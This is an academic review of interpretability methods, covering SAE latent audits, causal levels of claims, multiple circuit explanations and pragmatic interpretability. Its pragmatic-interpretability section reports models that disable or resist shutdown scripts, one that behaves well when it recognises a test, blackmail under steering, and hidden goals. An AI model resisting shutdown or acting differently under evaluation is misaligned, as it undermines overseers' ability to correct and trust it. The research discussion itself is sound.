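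Decodability is evidence that a state meets the first criterion, and a causal test provides evidence that it meets the second. The third requires that the state can be wrong. For example, a network that represents nouns should be able to misclassify the verb "run" as a noun and process it as one. Harding includes this criterion because representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation should explain why it fails.

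In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) accepts criteria similar to the first two and rejects the third. On his account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He claims only that these conditions are jointly sufficient.

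Yetman objects that the accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether someone using it will succeed. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver who never leaves the highways can rely on a map that shows everything except the highways wrongly. The representation and the procedure that uses it together explain the outcome. Harding could reply that the second map is accurate for the driver's task, since her criteria apply to one task at a time. Yetman answers that this loses too much explanatory power, because a map should help explain journeys between any two points in the city.

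The maps weaken Harding's reason for the third criterion more than the criterion itself. Both maps can be wrong, and one is wrong about most of the city, so neither is an example of a representation that cannot err. Yetman's only direct counterexample is knowledge, a representational state that can't be false. It is doubtful whether that carries over to a list of activations.

For the joint requirement, the two philosophers' dispute matters less than their agreement that a representation must both carry information and be used. That agreement supports requiring both decodability and a causal test for any claim that a network represents something. Neither philosopher requires the same state to recur in a second training run. An untrained network may carry plenty of information, but it has no competent behaviour for that information to support, so the condition on use would normally exclude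 it without a separate test.

### Latent 17,491

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe a convincing explanation that failed when they tested it further. They gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect-object prompts built from 29 names, eight places and eight objects. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They then compared the activity of all 24,576 latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at layer 8 between the failures and the successes. After a correction for the number of tests, 146 latents still differed significantly.

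Latent 17,491 had the largest difference, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. It was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". The latent was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". The model failed 42 of those and 19 of the other 255. A plausible explanation is that the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography, which disrupts the model's choice of name. In Harding's terms, the network would be misrepresenting house keys as encryption keys.

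If so, removing the latent should improve accuracy. With its contribution subtracted at every word position, the model answered two of the 45 prompts correctly (4.4%), compared with three (6.7%) before.

They also repeated the audit with five seeds. The seeds changed the prompts but not the network or the SAE, so this tested stability across data samples. The model still failed between 75% and 93% of the "keys" prompts in every run, but latent 17,491 ranked first only in the original run.

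In a third check, a classifier that used the 768 raw activations separated failures from successes about as well as one that used the SAE's top 100 latents (AUC of 0.929 and 0.927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Latent 17,491 alone reached 0.839. The SAE supplied a readable label but did not improve prediction.

The latent was a false lead, but its association with failure was real, with a corrected p-value below $10^{-10}$, because the latent's activation and the failures both followed from the word "keys". A stricter correction would have kept the latent at the top of the list. The intervention exposed the problem, so the audit is good evidence for adding a causal test to a correlation. It is weaker evidence for requiring all four tests, since the ablation had already overturned the simple explanation and the audit included no untrained-network control.

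The seed result is also weaker evidence against latent 17,491 than it seems. The latents that ranked first in the other four runs were 7,536 (twice), 10,960 and 19,149, all of which were in the original top five. Their original effect sizes ranged from 2.78 to 2.90, compared with 2.93 for latent 17,491. First place was close to a tie, so a small change in the prompts could decide it. A claim about the top latents as a group might well have been stable.

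### When the test is at fault

The main objection to requiring every test is that a claim can fail because of the test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give three explanations that their ablation can't separate. The latent may be a by-product of reading "keys" and never have affected the answer, several latents may share the effect so that removing one changes nothing, or the damage may happen before layer 8. A rule that counts every failure against the claim would treat all three alike, and in the second case it would reject a latent that does contribute to the model's failures.

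Defenders of strict standards reply that rejection need not be final. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* treats a partial pass as the normal verdict and "causally suggestive" as a publishable result. When two methods disagree, one of them may be flawed, they may be detecting different real properties, or the claim may be too vague. The disagreement is a finding to report. The framework reserves the verdict "disconfirmed" for claims whose specific predictions have failed or whose evidence is an artefact. By that standard, the ablation disconfirms the claim that removing latent 17,491 at layer 8 restores accuracy. The broader idea that the model's response to "keys" disrupts its choice of name remains open and can receive a stronger verdict if better evidence is found.

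The reply that a rejected claim can be accepted later, on better evidence, works well for research because it turns many false negatives into delays. It works less well when someone must act on the verdict now. It also assumes that the better evidence will come from a better test, not just more prompts. One such test would be to remove latents 17,491, 7,536, 10,960 and 19,149 together, since accuracy should rise if the four share the effect.

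## The case for choosing tests by the claim

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit supports the claim that latent 17,491 predicts failure on their prompts. No ablation could overturn this claim, because it is true whether or not the latent causes the failures. A researcher who requires every claim to pass a causal test would still have to reject it.

The alternative is to choose tests to fit the claim. A claim that information can be read from a network's activations needs held-out data and a sensible baseline but no causal test, while a claim that the network uses the information needs a strict causal test. Choosing tests this way avoids many false negatives. In the earlier example, true claims about distributed structure usually passed the decodability test but rarely passed all four. If a researcher asserts only decodability, the other three tests mostly guard against errors that don't apply to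 the claim.

The saving depends on readers taking the claim to mean only what it says.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, using a scheme from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of causal inference. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

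At the level of association, the researcher only observes the model. Let $h$ be the model's representation at some layer and let $y$ record whether the model refuses. A probe can test whether $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, meaning that knowing $h$ changes the probability of refusal. A positive result supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal.

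At the level of intervention, the researcher sets $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with $p(y)$. The "do" means that the researcher fixed the value, so it no longer depends on the prompt. If the two probabilities differ, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will be the same on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

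A counterfactual claim concerns a case that has already happened. For example, a model complied with a particular jailbreak, and the researcher wants to know whether it would have refused had $h$ been different. Pearl's method is to use the observed run to infer everything else that determined the outcome, change the one variable, and recompute the outcome with the rest held fixed. Activation patching makes the change, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it lacks the causal model needed for the other steps, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

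That seems too strict for claims about raw activations. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept. Replacing an activation may alter refusal, politeness and topic together, and the researcher can't tell from the rerun which of them mattered.

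Joshi and colleagues give several examples of claims that outrun their evidence:

- Patching a set of components changes a behaviour, and the researcher calls the set "the mechanism". The experiment shows that changing these components is enough to shift the behaviour on average. Other components might do the same, and the behaviour might survive without these.
- Adding a direction to the activations makes a model more polite, and the researcher concludes that the model represents politeness along it. The direction gives control over politeness, but it may mix several concepts or work through a route the model doesn't normally use.
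- A latent separates honest statements from dishonest ones, and the researcher labels it "honesty". If the honest examples were also more formal, "formality" would fit equally well.

Some of these gaps remain even when the evidence is at the right level, because rival circuits can pass the same intervention. Joshi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of identification. A researcher can therefore use Pearl's levels to choose what kind of test a claim needs, but not to decide how strict the test should be.

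### Repairing addition and carrying addition

In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke shows how much can depend on the verb in a claim. The study covers attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and five families of short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. It tests the claim that a head carries the requested operation, such as addition, in a form that would also work in another prompt.

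Quirke first set heads' outputs to zero to find heads whose removal hurt performance on one family of questions much more than on the others. For clock-time questions in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The next most affected family lost 0.486 nats. Simple probes also identified the question family from the selected heads, with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.93 across the three models.

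Quirke next removed the leading head and then restored its original activation, either where the model reads the question or where it produces the answer. Restoring it over the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing the head, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 6%. The head evidently does something useful while the model reads the question.

Moving the head's activation from one prompt to another seems to have brought over much of the source prompt's general context, with no sign of a specific instruction to add. Quirke took the activation from a question about, for example, the time some hours *after* noon and moved it into a matched question about the time some hours *before* noon. If the head carried an instruction to add, this should have pushed the model towards the sum. The log-probability of the source question's answer did rise, by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338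 when the activation came from a differently worded question that required the same operation as the target, and so had no new operation to transfer. Impossible times also became more probable.

In the main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads showed this kind of repair, and none passed the transfer test. One Llama head for digit questions had its damage repaired completely, yet moving its activation to another prompt changed the source answer by only 0.001.

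Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question family, with 25 questions per family, and many of the effects have no confidence interval. The difference between 1.209 and 1.338 could easily be noise, but this matters little here because a claim of specific transfer requires the first number to be clearly larger than the second.

It matters more whether the method could have detected a portable operation. Quirke checked this with two positive controls, cases where the answer was known to be yes. One used a function vector, a direction computed from worked examples that makes a model perform a task. Adding it to a Qwen prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the transfer experiments also had to override an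 explicit request.

The other positive control was a tiny network trained to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. In one of three seeds, the network stored the requested operation compactly, and the intervention raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best control. The other two seeds formed no strong compact state, so they couldn't test the method. Neither positive control involves an attention head in a full-size model overriding an explicit request, so Quirke does not conclude that the heads lack a portable operation.

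Even a perfectly sensitive transfer test would be the wrong test for some claims about heads. A head might help a model add by producing a signal that later layers can use only in the original prompt. The head would then fail the transfer test, even though the claim "this head helps the model answer these questions" would be true. Quirke reserves the test for claims about a reusable state. Requiring transfer for every causal claim would bring back the false negatives that choosing tests by the claim is supposed to avoid.

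### One control for each inference

Eftekharizadeh applies the same idea to the controls. The cue in that study, a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, made three models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models explained their choices afterwards, two mentioned the expert in under 2% of cases and the third in 6.4%. The cue may not affect the computation that writes the explanation, or it may influence that computation without appearing in the text.

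To tell them apart, Eftekharizadeh kept the model's answer fixed, changed which option the expert had named, and measured next-word probabilities just before the explanation began. Researchers might offer three kinds of evidence that the explanation depends on the cue, but each could also arise for reasons unrelated to the cue, so each needs its own control.

| Evidence | Alternative explanation | Control | Result |
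|---|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the cue's effect | These components matter for any fluent text | Random components of the same type from the same layers | Selected components had 1.85 times the random effect; the preset minimum was 2 |
| Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the output | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue | 0.194 with the original cue, 0.189 with the other |
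| A direction predicts which option the expert named | The information is readable but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled labels | The scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect |

The copied activations show why the control matters. Copying them had an effect of 0.194, but activations with the wrong cue had almost the same effect, so the result is little evidence that the explanation reuses the earlier computation.

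The scrambled-label control needs a little more explanation. The original procedure estimates how each option letter shifts the activations when the expert names it, and uses the difference between two letters as the direction $v$. For the control, Eftekharizadeh shuffled the letters separately for each training question and ran the same code again. The resulting direction reflects whatever the procedure picks up from the data apart from the identity of the option. The intervention then erases the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

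$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v \rangle v.$$

Eftekharizadeh expressed the effect as a share of the natural effect, which is what happens when the expert really names a different option. In the three-billion-parameter Llama mentioned earlier, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the natural effect. Let $\theta$ be this effect and $\theta_0$ the scrambled direction's effect. To pass the test, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $|\theta_0|/|\theta|$ must be below 0.5. The estimates of this ratio, 0.61 to 0.76, were already above that limit.

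The remaining 24 to 39% of the effect could still be specific to the cue. The limit of one half is a convention, although Eftekharizadeh set it before seeing the test data. Scrambling also changes which pairs of letters the procedure can learn from. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger change to the activations does not explain the scrambled direction's effect.

A fourth model, a Llama with one billion parameters, did pass. The successful intervention replaced the activation's component along the direction with the value it takes under the other cue. The effect was only 0.00047 on the same scale, but it exceeded both controls in all three seeds. However, the larger effect could be explained by larger edits alone. The edits were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. Although all the directions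 had the same length, the size of an edit depends on how much the activations vary along its direction.

The design is also ambiguous because the model's answer stayed fixed, so changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model. Eftekharizadeh recorded the pass, reported both problems alongside it, and did not change the rule afterwards. This is sensible for a test that a true claim should pass but that cannot establish the claim alone.

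The other three models all received the verdict "not established", but their results were very different. The smallest Qwen model showed no measurable effect. The largest showed an effect about 0.01% the size of the natural effect. The Llama model showed a larger effect, but scrambled labels reproduced most of it. A researcher deciding what to try next would need these details as well as the verdict.

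### Belief as a matter of degree

Choosing tests by the claim sometimes means adding tests. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for saying that a language model's internal representation works like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the representation should usually mark true statements as true, on subjects where the model can be expected to know the answer.
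- **Coherence:** it should treat paraphrases alike, and its verdict on "A and B" should fit its verdicts on A and on B.
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model should draw on the representation, in the way one draws on a belief, to decide what to write.

Accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any usable set of statements, such as being both true and easy to verify online. In earlier work, the two philosophers examined probes that had performed well on data without negations, which included statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added statements with "not", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. Coherence is not enough either, since a probe that tracked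 "most Westerners believe this" could also give reasonably consistent answers.

The standard of use is the hardest to test. For a claim about grammar, a researcher can edit the representation of "people" from plural to singular and check whether the model now predicts "is" instead of "are". Beliefs have no such fixed consequence. An informative model and a deceptive model would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things. A researcher could push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether the model's advice for a rainy day gets worse. If the advice stays the same, the model may not use the representation, or something else may lead it to recommend an umbrella.

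Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, a point they repeat for coherence and uniformity, and they set no pass marks. The better a representation does on the standards, the more useful they think it is to call it a belief. A belief representation that is somewhat inconsistent, as human beliefs are, is therefore less likely to be discarded under their proposal than under a joint requirement. But the proposal also makes it harder to say when someone has wrongly attributed a belief.

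The uniformity standard shows why a cut-off would be awkward. Other researchers found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, but they expect the evidence to change as methods improve. They include the standard because people can't make much use of a belief representation if they have to search for it again in every subject.

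Only two of the standards closely match any of the four tests discussed here. Accuracy corresponds to decodability, and use corresponds to the causal test. Coherence and uniformity resemble a stability test across contexts. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require the same representation to appear in a second training run, and they hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while a model's weights are still changing. They also drop Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent, arguing that anything that can mark statements true or false can mark one wrongly.

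### Disclosing the assumptions

Even a well-chosen test supports a claim only under certain assumptions, which Lin and Liu want researchers to state. For example, a researcher who patches activations to identify a circuit assumes that the chosen components include every causal route to the behaviour, that patching doesn't activate a normally dormant route, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour. One assumption behind using a probe followed by ablation is that the information sits in a small part of the network, which is false for distributed structure.

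Under Lin and Liu's proposal, authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim. If they are, they would explain why their evidence singles out the claimed cause and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, analyze what happens if it is false, or describe the finding that would count against it. They would also discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. Lin and Liu ask NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three major machine learning conferences, to add these points to their submission checklists.

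Proponents of this approach follow the example of econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions behind it. The practice hasn't ended disputes over causes, but it lets critics challenge specific assumptions. Under the same practice, the researchers who described the indirect-object circuit would have had to state that the attention heads they identified include all the routes by which the model picks the name. Reviewers could then have asked for evidence before publication.

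Unlike an extra test in a joint requirement, disclosure doesn't reject any claims, so it creates no false negatives of its own. It prevents false positives only if reviewers and readers act on what they learn. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate, and propose telling reviewers how to distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

Their two audits differ in how well they show that such sections are missing. For the ten papers, one coder searched the main texts and found that six discussed their assumptions in part. For the 30 papers, the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could establish that the abstracts mentioned no such section, but not that the papers lacked one. The figure of 0 out of 30 therefore goes further than its evidence.

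### Weak words and strong impressions

If the required tests depend on how a claim is worded, authors can avoid the strict ones by choosing weaker words. A researcher who has only a probe could write that "information about refusal is present in layer 12", skip the causal test, and let readers conclude that layer 12 makes the model refuse. Lin and Liu concede that authors can escape their requirements by framing a claim descriptively. They would forbid abstracts that could be read either way, but the sentence about layer 12 can mislead readers even though it accurately describes what a probe can show.

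The best available evidence on wording is a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims from 50 papers. Language models did most of the coding, with human oversight, and compared the level of each claim's wording with the level of its evidence. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. In 12.4% of them the gap was two levels, as when an author reports a probing result with the words "the model encodes". Claims that allowed a stronger reading were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space probably doesn't explain the wording.

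Overstatement is currently common, and weak wording is hardly the field's main problem. But these authors had no particular reason to weaken their wording, and a rule that let them skip a difficult experiment by doing so would give them one. The pilot doesn't show how they would respond. It does suggest that authors can match their wording to their evidence, since the average share of overstated claims was 35% in applied papers, compared with 64% in papers on circuit discovery.

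The exact figures are unstable. When the main annotating model repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Seven language models all agreed on the level of the wording for only about a third of the claims. Even the scheme's designers classified "encodes", a very common verb, inconsistently. Their instructions for annotators place it at the counterfactual level, while their checklist for authors places "X encodes Y" at the level of association. Reviewers applying such a scheme would probably disagree just as often. They would do better to ask what the researcher measured and what result would have shown the claim to be false.

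Careful wording does not guarantee a careful reading either. Joshi and colleagues themselves write that removing part-of-speech information had a minimal effect on BERT's language modelling, but the effect was large in Elazar and colleagues' experiment with masked words. In this case, the mistake understated a causal effect. The pilot measured what a sentence could be taken to mean, but not what readers concluded from it. A direct test would give readers the same probing result in several wordings and ask them to predict the outcome of an ablation.

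Until someone runs that test, the most practical answer to the objection is to make authors name the stronger claim they have not tested. The checklist from Joshi and colleagues partly does this, since it includes questions about which alternatives remain open and where the finding does not apply. The sentence about layer 12 would need to be followed by a statement that the experiment did not test whether the model uses the information. This adds one sentence and leads to no rejection, though readers may still forget the warning.

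A company that plans to prevent harmful answers by editing layer 12 is claiming that the edit will change the model's behavior. Even if the original author described the probe modestly, the company needs evidence from interventions on prompts like those its users will write.

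## The case for judging a finding by its usefulness

That company could test its edit on its users' prompts without determining what layer 12 represents. Some researchers would judge most interpretability work roughly this way. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now measure progress by results on practical problems in making advanced AI safe.

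### Goals, proxy tasks and baselines

The researcher starts with a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from acting differently when someone tests them. Since future models aren't available, the researcher picks a proxy task, something measurable on a current model that should track progress towards the goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince the researcher that they had made progress towards the goal.

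The main example is Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. When Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, and the researchers got the result with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

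Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first and moving to complicated ones only when those fail. In one of their investigations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so the team did not need to examine its activations. Simple baselines like this are similar to matched controls because they show how much of a method's success is not due to the method itself.

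A researcher can still claim to understand something, but has to turn the claim into a prediction that could fail. For example, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model answer harmful requests. Nanda and colleagues trust a prediction about behaviour more than the finding that a latent has some causal effect and a plausible label.

### Why a better score may mean little

The team distrusts internal measures partly because of its own experience. It spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. A perfect reconstruction would have been very informative but seemed highly unrealistic, and the team could not tell what a somewhat smaller error meant for what an SAE could do.

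Joshi and colleagues, who criticise the pragmatic view, explain why reconstruction error says so little about individual latents. In the notation used earlier, any invertible matrix $A$ gives

$$b + Dz = b + (DA)(A^{-1}z).$$

The remixed dictionary $DA$, with coefficients $A^{-1}z$, therefore rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the original. The sparsity penalty excludes most of these remixes because they make more latents active, but several different sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well.

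Automatic interpretability scores have a different weakness. Typically, a language model writes a description of a latent, and the score measures how well that description predicts when the latent is active on held-out text. A description can get a high score even if the latent has no effect on the output or the network is untrained.

The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few latents would handle unfamiliar data better than other probes, but this was largely false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget information. But they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as latents that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing mentioned. The team cut back its SAE research as a result, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction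 scores.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which Méloux and colleagues wrote before their work on dead salmon, provides the best theoretical support for the pragmatic view. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, so it was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

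They searched in two ways. In one, they looked for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, then labelled each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. In the other, they started with an algorithm (a formula that builds XOR from simpler gates) and looked for sets of neurons that might hold its intermediate values. They tested these mappings between values and neurons with interchange interventions.

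| What they searched for | Criterion | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit alone computes XOR with perfect accuracy | 85 |
| Gate labels for the neurons of a circuit | Every label is consistent with the neuron's activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Locations for two chosen algorithms | Perfect interchange intervention accuracy | 159 |

The circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR at this depth and tried only two of them on this network. Both fitted perfectly in at least one location.

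One neuron can have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the researcher treats everything above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. Either choice leads to further choices in the next layer, so the possible interpretations multiply.

The totals probably overstate the disagreement somewhat. A circuit didn't have to be minimal to count, so some of the 85 may differ only by a redundant connection. The more troubling result is that two different algorithms passed the same strict causal test.

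When Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks where a search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit still didn't single out one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models might therefore have fewer explanations too, since they have to do many things at once.

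The evidence from larger networks is limited. Méloux and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They take this as a sign that the problem persists in larger networks, but those layers had only three units each, the same width as in the XOR network.

### Why further tests may not settle it

If two explanations predict the same result for every test, they pass or fail together, no matter how many tests there are. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

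Suppose 85 researchers each find a different one of the XOR circuits and claim it is *the* circuit. At most one of them is right. All 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly, so the test accepts every claim, including at least 84 false ones, and its false-pass rate is 100%. If the researchers claim only that their circuits are sufficient to compute XOR, all 85 are right.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current criteria can't guarantee a unique explanation, which leaves open whether stricter ones could. One stricter criterion would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead avoids choosing between explanations. It presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first producing one.

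*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a dispute over a method for locating variables inside a network. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that the method's interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still allowed them to predict and control the model's behaviour. A pragmatist may see no need to choose between these positions, because the explanation served its purpose if that purpose was prediction and control.

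### Tools that fail and tools turned away

On the pragmatic view, evaluators judge whether a tool does a certain job. A false positive is then a tool that they accept but that fails in use, and a false negative is a useful tool that they reject.

These errors can differ from errors about the network. If a second pair of prompts had produced a rather different direction for test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, a stability test would have counted against the first direction. But if both directions exposed the same hidden misbehaviour, rejecting either would have been a mistake in the pragmatic sense. An SAE classifier with sensible labels might do well on internal measures but still be a false positive if it fails on unfamiliar data.

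A finding's usefulness can depend on whether it is the right explanation. Someone who wants a smaller network that computes XOR can use any of the 85 circuits. But someone who deletes one circuit to stop a network from computing XOR needs to know whether the rest of the network can still compute it. A company trying to remove a dangerous ability has the same problem, because more than one circuit might produce that ability.

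### Success that doesn't carry over

A tool can succeed on the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn about this, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

Some of their favoured examples have the same weakness. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams tried to discover it. The teams had access to a dataset with a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this would work on a real hidden goal. The fix for shutdown resistance didn't fully carry over either, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally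 resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt.

Joshi and colleagues turn this into a general objection. They argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point to model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and to probes that fail on new kinds of data. Both sides cite the poor generalisation of SAE classifiers. Nanda and colleagues think it shows that proxy tasks are valuable, because they exposed a weakness that reconstruction scores had not, while Joshi and colleagues think it shows that the training data hadn't determined which features should generalise.

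The objection is partly right. A pragmatist can often test the tool on new data without a unique explanation. Joshi and colleagues accept that the precision required depends on the task. A classifier still works when the latents are remixed, as long as the two classes stay separable, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual components. But nobody can test a tool on a model that doesn't exist yet. A researcher needs some reason beyond the tool's past success to expect it to work there, and knowing why it worked is an obvious candidate.

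The same difficulty arises when the model exists but nobody can check the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates tools for explaining unusual behaviour, using prompt changes to check what affects the behaviour. Developers also use such tools on questions whose answers can't be checked, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. A tool that fails on the checkable questions is unlikely to be reliable on these. Success on this proxy is weaker evidence, because the causes that prompt changes can reveal may only partly overlap with those the tool has to find in practice.

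Judging a finding by its usefulness also still depends on claims about what the model represents. The 8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is informative only if the intervention removed the model's awareness of the test without adding a tendency to misbehave. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the direction contained such a tendency, but they think it is important to check. Anthropic's team also found several directions that completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. The model may still have been aware of the test without saying so, or the directions that did produce blackmail may have contained something else. We can't tell which from the rate of misbehaviour, since a higher rate is not in itself a success. We need evidence about the directions, including matched controls.

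### Disagreements about goals and about facts

Part of the dispute is over what researchers should aim for. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work, while Nanda and colleagues want their research to be useful within about ten years. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants both deeper theory and a clear path from analysis to better models. A few months before Nanda and colleagues published their Sonnet 4.5 example, he wrote that he still couldn't point to a success story for interpretability in safety. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behaviour for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

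The disagreement with the joint requirement is often of this kind too. A researcher can consistently use the Sonnet 4.5 direction as a tool and reject the claim that it represents awareness of tests, because the tool and the claim have different standards. The pragmatic view is closer to choosing tests to suit the claim. Under both, the company would test its edit to layer 12 on realistic prompts. They differ more over claims that aren't tied to a practical task, such as the claim that part of speech can be decoded from BERT. A pragmatist would ask why this claim matters even after a researcher had established it.

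Other disagreements are about facts. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that when a field pursues both understanding and better task scores, work on the scores will crowd out work on understanding. Another factual question is how many explanations of a language model would survive stricter criteria, and researchers can't answer it by studying tiny XOR networks.

It would be most useful to know whether the four tests predict which tools keep working. Researchers could record which tests each of a few dozen steering directions passes, then try all the directions on new prompts and other models in the same family. If the directions that pass all four tests keep working more often than those that only beat a simple baseline, pragmatists have their own reason to adopt the tests. If they don't, requiring all four would lose its practical justification for steering directions, though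 a claim about what a direction represents would still need evidence about the model.

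## What a comparison with an untrained network can and cannot show

A researcher adding the untrained-network control to that experiment would first have to choose a random network. Trained networks differ from random ones in more than what they have learned. For instance, training can greatly change the overall size of the weights, which affects the activations regardless of what the weights encode.

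The comparison also depends on whether the otherwise random network keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer processes them. Training tends to give related words similar embeddings, so a network that keeps them already receives a good deal of learned structure. A network with random embeddings receives none, but it can still tell words apart because each word has its own numbers, which are the same wherever it occurs.

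The researcher also has to refit the probe or SAE on the random network. Random weights produce differently arranged activations, so a direction found in the trained network would almost certainly fail there, whether or not the claim about the trained network is true.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried several of these options on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained new SAEs on each version of each model.

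| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Fresh random numbers each time a word occurs | Trained |

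In the noise control a word has no consistent representation, so a sound method should find nothing to describe.

To score an SAE, the language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 of the SAE's latents and then judged from each description whether the words marked in a passage had activated the latent.

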